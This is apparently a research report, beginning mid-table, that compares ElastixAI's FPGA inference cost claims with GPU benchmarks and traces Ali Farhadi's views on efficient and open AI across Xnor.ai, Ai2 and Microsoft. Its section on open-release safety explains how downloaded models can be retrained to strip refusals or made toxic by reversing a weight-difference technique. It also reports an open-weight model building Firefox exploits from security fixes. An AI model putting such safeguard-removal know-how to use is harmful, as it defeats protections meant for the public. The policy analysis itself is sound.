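| ElastixAI, February | Up to 50 times lower total cost of ownership | 80% less | GPUs in general |
| James, February | 10 to 50 times lower, depending on speed per user | 5 times less per token at equal throughput | Nvidia's B200 for cost; no specific chip for power |
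| Nenni, March | Up to 10 times lower per inference | Up to 5 times more efficient | GPU systems in general |

The power figures agree, since 80% less is the same as five times less, but the cost figures differ. The maximum saving Rastegari promised in March was the minimum Naderiparizi had promised in February. They may have been measuring different things, because total cost of ownership covers buying and running a whole deployment, while "cost per inference" could mean something narrower. The company seems more comfortable with the figure of ten times. Naderiparizi claims "10X+ more tokens per dollar" in his slides for the 2026 MLSys conference, *ElastixAI Enables The Agent Economy*, again without naming a chip.

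Even a tenfold saving would be remarkable, because the 99% figure makes GPUs look worse at inference than they are. It applies to a GPU serving a single user. A GPU can read the weights once and use them to compute the next token for hundreds of people, which puts much of its idle arithmetic capacity to use, but each person's tokens arrive more slowly.

Nvidia's B200 is already very cheap to run when it serves many people at once. *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, a benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts its cost at $0.011 per million tokens when each user gets 50 tokens per second. Naderiparizi used gpt-oss-120b as the example in his slides, but neither the slides nor the launch announcement gives a comparable price. ElastixAI would have to serve a million tokens for about $0.001 to be ten times cheaper on that benchmark.

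It would have a higher cost to beat at higher speeds. In SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*, which uses shorter inputs, the cost on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack rises from $0.03 per million tokens at 132 tokens per second per user to $0.09 at 256. This fits Naderiparizi's explanation that the advantage depends on speed, and suggests that any 50-fold saving would apply to unusually fast service.

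The argument about number formats is also weaker against the B200 than against the H100, because the B200 has its own 4-bit circuits. Rewirable circuits also run more slowly than fixed ones. Apex Compute's FPGA prototype runs at 333 megahertz, while the custom chip it is developing should run at 1.6 gigahertz. GPUs have far more mature software as well. ElastixAI tries to get around this with a plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, so that customers don't have to rewrite their applications.

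James reports that an Elastix rack uses 17 to 19 kilowatts and ordinary air cooling, while a GB200 NVL72 needs 120 to 200 kilowatts and liquid cooling. This is an advantage for anyone with an older data center. But James doesn't give the number of tokens each rack produces, so the figures are little help in comparing efficiency. The founders told James that FPGA makers and data center operators had helped validate their figures, but FPGA makers have chips to sell, and a published benchmark would be more convincing.

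ElastixAI planned to ship its first racks in mid-2026, but no press report through early December appears to confirm that it did. The company had something working by the MLSys conference, where Naderiparizi invited people to see it at the booth, and it may have supplied early customers without announcing it. Some customers might not need a rack from ElastixAI, since Rastegari told Nenni that they could also buy tokens from a service the company runs, or buy the hardware themselves and subscribe to the software.

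## How far did Xnor.ai shape Farhadi's views on open and efficient AI?

Farhadi argued for cheap, private AI when he ran Xnor.ai and for open AI when he ran Ai2. He does not appear to have said publicly that Xnor.ai led him to either view. His interest in efficiency began before Xnor.ai and continued through both jobs and at Microsoft. His case for openness seems to come mostly from academic research and Ai2.

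### The case against the cloud, 2017 to 2019

When Xnor.ai launched, Farhadi told Xconomy that he imagined a $5 computer with a camera on every street corner. "No data needs to leave your device," he said. Keeping the data on the device wouldn't stop the camera's owner from using it to watch people.

He made a fuller argument two years later in TechTalks' *The cloud is becoming AI’s bottleneck* (2019). He said AI wasn't everywhere yet mainly because it depended on the cloud. A smart camera cost $200, and he thought a truly smart home needed 20 or 30 of them, which comes to $4,000 to $6,000 before any cloud fees. He had none at home because he didn't want a picture of his daughter's room on someone's server. He said he would never get into a car driven by an algorithm in the cloud. He warned that if billions of devices relied on the cloud, the carbon footprint would "damage the planet significantly".

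By then Xnor.ai had a 30-layer vision network running at 32 frames per second on a $2 FPGA, and Farhadi expected a custom chip to cost only a few cents. He accepted that applications needing frequent updates or a lot of data would stay in the cloud.

He did not argue for open source in either interview. Xnor.ai's customers did not need the cloud, but they still needed a license from Xnor.ai, as Wyze discovered.

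### The case for openness, 2023 to early 2026

Farhadi called for a "radical approach to openness" when Ai2 announced his return in 2023. At a Madrona conference that October, he argued that AI had advanced because researchers built on each other's published work, and that closing off AI development would slow progress. He said releasing only the weights was "barely not enough", by which he presumably meant not nearly enough. Anyone building a similar model, he argued, would still have to run hundreds of expensive experiments to work out how the developer had made the original, using more energy and water each time. He wanted developers to publish their training data too, so that researchers could study its effect on a model's behavior.

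The New York Times profiled him the same month under the headline *An Industry Insider Drives an Open Alternative to Big Tech's A.I.* "We're pushing for a glass box," he told the paper, in a remark Ai2 (2023) quoted in its newsletter. The phrase plays on "black box", a system whose workings nobody can see. He added that opening everything up would let people explain "partly what's happening inside". The explanation would be only partial because a researcher can have all of a model's data and weights and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

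Farhadi gave his most careful definition of an open model in a written statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023. He called a model open when its developer releases the training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. He asked Congress to pay for public computing infrastructure and to give developers some legal protection, since publishing a dataset can lead to copyright complaints that a company avoids by keeping its data secret. He thought it was too early to regulate explainability.

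In February 2025 Farhadi told O'Brien that open-weight models such as Meta's were "great" but weren't open source. He suspected that companies withheld their training data because it was valuable and some of it was "questionable". GeekWire reported a similar response from Hanna Hajishirzi when OpenAI released open-weight models later that year.

Farhadi used the term "open source" less strictly when he discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said on the GeekWire podcast that its success was "a proof point that open source will win" and that the United States could keep its edge only by promoting open approaches. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes DeepSeek's models as open-weight, and they also weren't open source by the definition Farhadi gave O'Brien.

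He also expected models to become smaller and more varied. In 2024 he told The Letter Two that there would be a "ginormous ocean of models", each good at particular things, and that "less is now the new more". His example was Molmo, which he said Ai2 had trained on 600,000 or 700,000 images, while a competitor used 6 billion. He dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal of several leading companies, as "marketing jargon", and joked that he would make any student who used the term graduate six months late.

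### Is open release safe?

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can block an abusive user or correct a fault for everyone at once. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep the faulty version, or retrain the model to remove safeguards such as refusals to help with a cyberattack.

A technique that Farhadi described in his 2023 talk shows how easy it can be to change a model's behavior. To make a model less toxic, researchers first train a copy of it to be more toxic. They then subtract the difference between the two sets of weights from the original:

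new weights = original − (toxic copy − original)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.58 in the toxic copy. Subtracting the difference, 0.08, from the original gives a new weight of 0.42. Farhadi said the resulting model was as accurate as the original and ten times less toxic. But anyone with the new weights can also make a toxic copy and add the difference instead of subtracting it, for far less than it costs to train a model from scratch.

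The strongest recent evidence of danger from open models comes from cybersecurity. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw it corrects. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models can probably do this too, but their owners can monitor for it and cut off the users responsible.

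Farhadi replies that openness lets more people find and fix problems. He told the Senate forum that "closed and safe are not synonyms". In Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024), he asked whether it was better to face a "hypothetical threat" that only a handful of people could fix, or to have millions of experts ready to help. He also said the industry had lost the public's trust by deploying AI too early.

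The argument about experts applies better to finding faults than to repairing them. When volunteers fix a bug in ordinary open-source software, most users install the update, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. The word "hypothetical" was also easier to defend in June 2024 than after the Firefox result.

Good evidence supports the other half of the reply, that outsiders can inspect and reproduce open work. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool and Yuan He's research on names both depended on public training data. But few open releases allow this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none provided all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Fully open models exist, and Mozilla praises a Swiss one, but the most capable open models are generally open-weight.

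So the strongest open models carry most of the risk but offer only part of the scientific benefit. Farhadi's kind of openness is easier to defend, partly because Ai2's models are too weak to be very dangerous. Releasing a fully open model as capable as the best closed ones would be harder to defend, and he doesn't seem to have said whether he would do it.

Farhadi told The Letter Two that safety was more a technical problem than a policy one, because researchers still couldn't control what a model had learned or reliably correct it. He said that telling people not to misuse a model would not make it safer. That is a fair criticism of many rules, but it also applies to the license Ai2 was using in 2023, which restricted how people could use its models. Farhadi said there should be regulation, though he thought a wrong policy would be much worse than none. According to Mozilla, Washington debated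 a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A small gap between open and closed models means that people who rely on open models give up little, but also that dangerous abilities soon become available to everyone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index.

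On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The table gives the gap on the day each model's weights came out.

| Model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
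| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Farhadi said in late 2024 that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing. These figures show no steady trend in the gap since then, although open models have kept up with a fast-moving field. The figures only weakly support his advice to the United States, because American companies lead with closed models and a Chinese company leads among open ones.

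Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger. The gap is also wider in cybersecurity, where misuse is most worrying. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the best open-weight model in this area, GLM-5.3, to closed models from six or seven months earlier. Defenders who can use the best closed models therefore have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download something similar.

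### Efficiency at Microsoft

In August 2026, five months after joining Microsoft, Farhadi told GeekWire that he was still "a big advocate of open source". He said Western developers now offered more open-source models worth taking seriously than during his time at Ai2, and companies were building businesses on them. He did not rule out an open release from Microsoft, but none seemed to be planned for the near term. Asked about AGI, Farhadi, who heads a Superintelligence team, said, "I don't understand what that means".

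He was more enthusiastic about cost. He thought companies would compete more on cost, reliability and specialization than on building ever larger models. He called matching a rival's quality at a fraction of the cost "just a no-brainer", and saw specializing a model for one industry as a way to do it. Microsoft would also keep each customer's data and working methods private. At Ai2 he had wanted developers to publish their data, but the two positions don't really conflict, since a hospital, for example, can't publish its patients' records.

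Microsoft's next seven models, released on November 17 and advertised mainly on price, fit this argument closely. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. It also reports that MAI Code 2 costs about 40% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and is 98% as good at coding, and that it costs 5% as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and performs 96% as well.

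If both price comparisons are right, Opus 5.5 costs about eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the saving depends heavily on which competitor Microsoft picks. A low price also doesn't prove that a model is cheap to run, because Microsoft can afford to sell at a loss. There is also some evidence that training was efficient. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he told staff the model had needed only a quarter as much computing power as its rival.

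Microsoft's AI division is very different, according to John Langford, a machine learning researcher who left the company in the fall of 2026. He helped set up AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people in Microsoft Research that the company moved into the AI division in early September. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that the division's leaders believe in "scaling, and aggressively not research". Scaling means improving models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data.

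Langford accepts that bigger models are better and that the gains from scale are easier to predict, but he argues that research produces gains too. He cites experiments at ByteDance suggesting that a variant of his group's design, the Full Bandwidth Transformer, might perform like an ordinary model twice its size. That could halve the cost of training and running a model, in an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars.

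He blames the leaders who came from Inflection, the startup that Mustafa Suleyman ran before he joined Microsoft, and doesn't mention Farhadi, who came from Ai2. Langford also has a grievance, since Microsoft broke up his group against his wishes. But Farhadi was running a large part of the division by then, so the criticism bears on his work too.

Langford and Microsoft could both be right. Langford writes that most of the effort in a company devoted to scaling goes into data, and better data can make a model cheaper for a given quality without new research on its design, so the November prices don't refute him. In principle, Farhadi seems closer to Langford than to the leadership Langford describes. In February 2026, he told an audience at Columbia University that breakthroughs come from "systematic thinking" and not from "shortcuts or quick hacks" (Young, 2026, *Approaching AI Like a Scientist*).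 A month later he joined Microsoft, having left Ai2 largely because it couldn't afford to train very large models.

### Who connects these views to Xnor.ai?

| Link | Who drew it |
|---|---|
| Expensive GPU servers inspired Xnor.ai | Farhadi, to Xconomy |
| His career, including Xnor.ai, informs his views on transparency | Farhadi, to the Senate forum, in general terms |
| His expertise in running models on small devices informs his later work | The host of the Madrona conference, who had invested in Xnor.ai |
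| An industry insider is leading the open alternative | The New York Times, in a headline that doesn't name Xnor.ai |
| Ai2's and Microsoft's cheaper models continue Xnor.ai's work | Inference |
| Working for closed companies turned him toward openness | Inference |

The best evidence that Xnor.ai shaped Farhadi's views on efficiency is a technical detail in his Madrona talk. He described indexing a billion images in 8 gigabytes of memory, small enough for a personal device, and credited "our favorite binary" encoding. That works out to 64 bits per image. Describing each image with 512 ordinary 32-bit numbers would take about 2,000 gigabytes. XNOR-Net saved memory in much the same way, and "our favorite" sounds like a reference to it, but Farhadi didn't mention Xnor.ai.

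Ai2 also returned to on-device AI under Farhadi. In February 2025 it released an iPhone app that ran one of its language models offline, promising better privacy. The app resembles what Xnor.ai had been selling, but in GeekWire's report Ai2's researchers, rather than Farhadi, made the case for running models on the device. In a separate GeekWire article, Farhadi said that being open wasn't enough and that people also had to be able to use the technology.

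By his own account, Farhadi's concern with cost began before Xnor.ai, with his students' requests for GPU servers. Running the company probably strengthened it, since he spent three years selling to people who cared about cents and battery life. But Ai2 had its own interest in efficiency. While Farhadi was at Xnor.ai, the institute published *Green AI* (2019), a paper on the environmental impact of training large models, which he later cited to the Senate forum.

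Farhadi's efficiency goals also changed. Xnor.ai reduced the resources needed to run a model on a customer's own device. At Ai2 he talked mostly about the cost of training, and about sharing experiments so that others didn't have to repeat them. Microsoft sells cheap models that customers can't download, so customers depend on someone else's data center, a problem Farhadi had complained about in 2019. Almost every AI company now competes on price, so his history at Xnor.ai isn't needed to explain why Microsoft does.

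The case that Xnor.ai shaped Farhadi's views on openness is much weaker. Xnor.ai licensed its software, and Apple is secretive; in 2024 Farhadi still wouldn't tell The Letter Two exactly what he had done there. Losing access to other people's work may have made him value openness more, and the Wyze episode shows what can happen to a customer who depends on closed software, but he doesn't seem to have used either to argue for openness.

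To explain his views to the Senate forum, Farhadi cited ELMo, an influential language model that Ai2 released openly in 2018, and Ai2's public collection of coronavirus research from 2020. Both came out before he was chief executive, and Ai2 had announced OLMo before it hired him for that job. He was also a longtime professor in a field where people normally publish their methods, as he and Rastegari did with XNOR-Net a year before they started Xnor.ai.

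Farhadi's job at Ai2 also gave him a reason to argue for openness, which was Ai2's main difference from its richer competitors. After he moved to Microsoft, he kept making the argument about cost, and it became part of how Microsoft sells its models. He now supports openness in a personal capacity.
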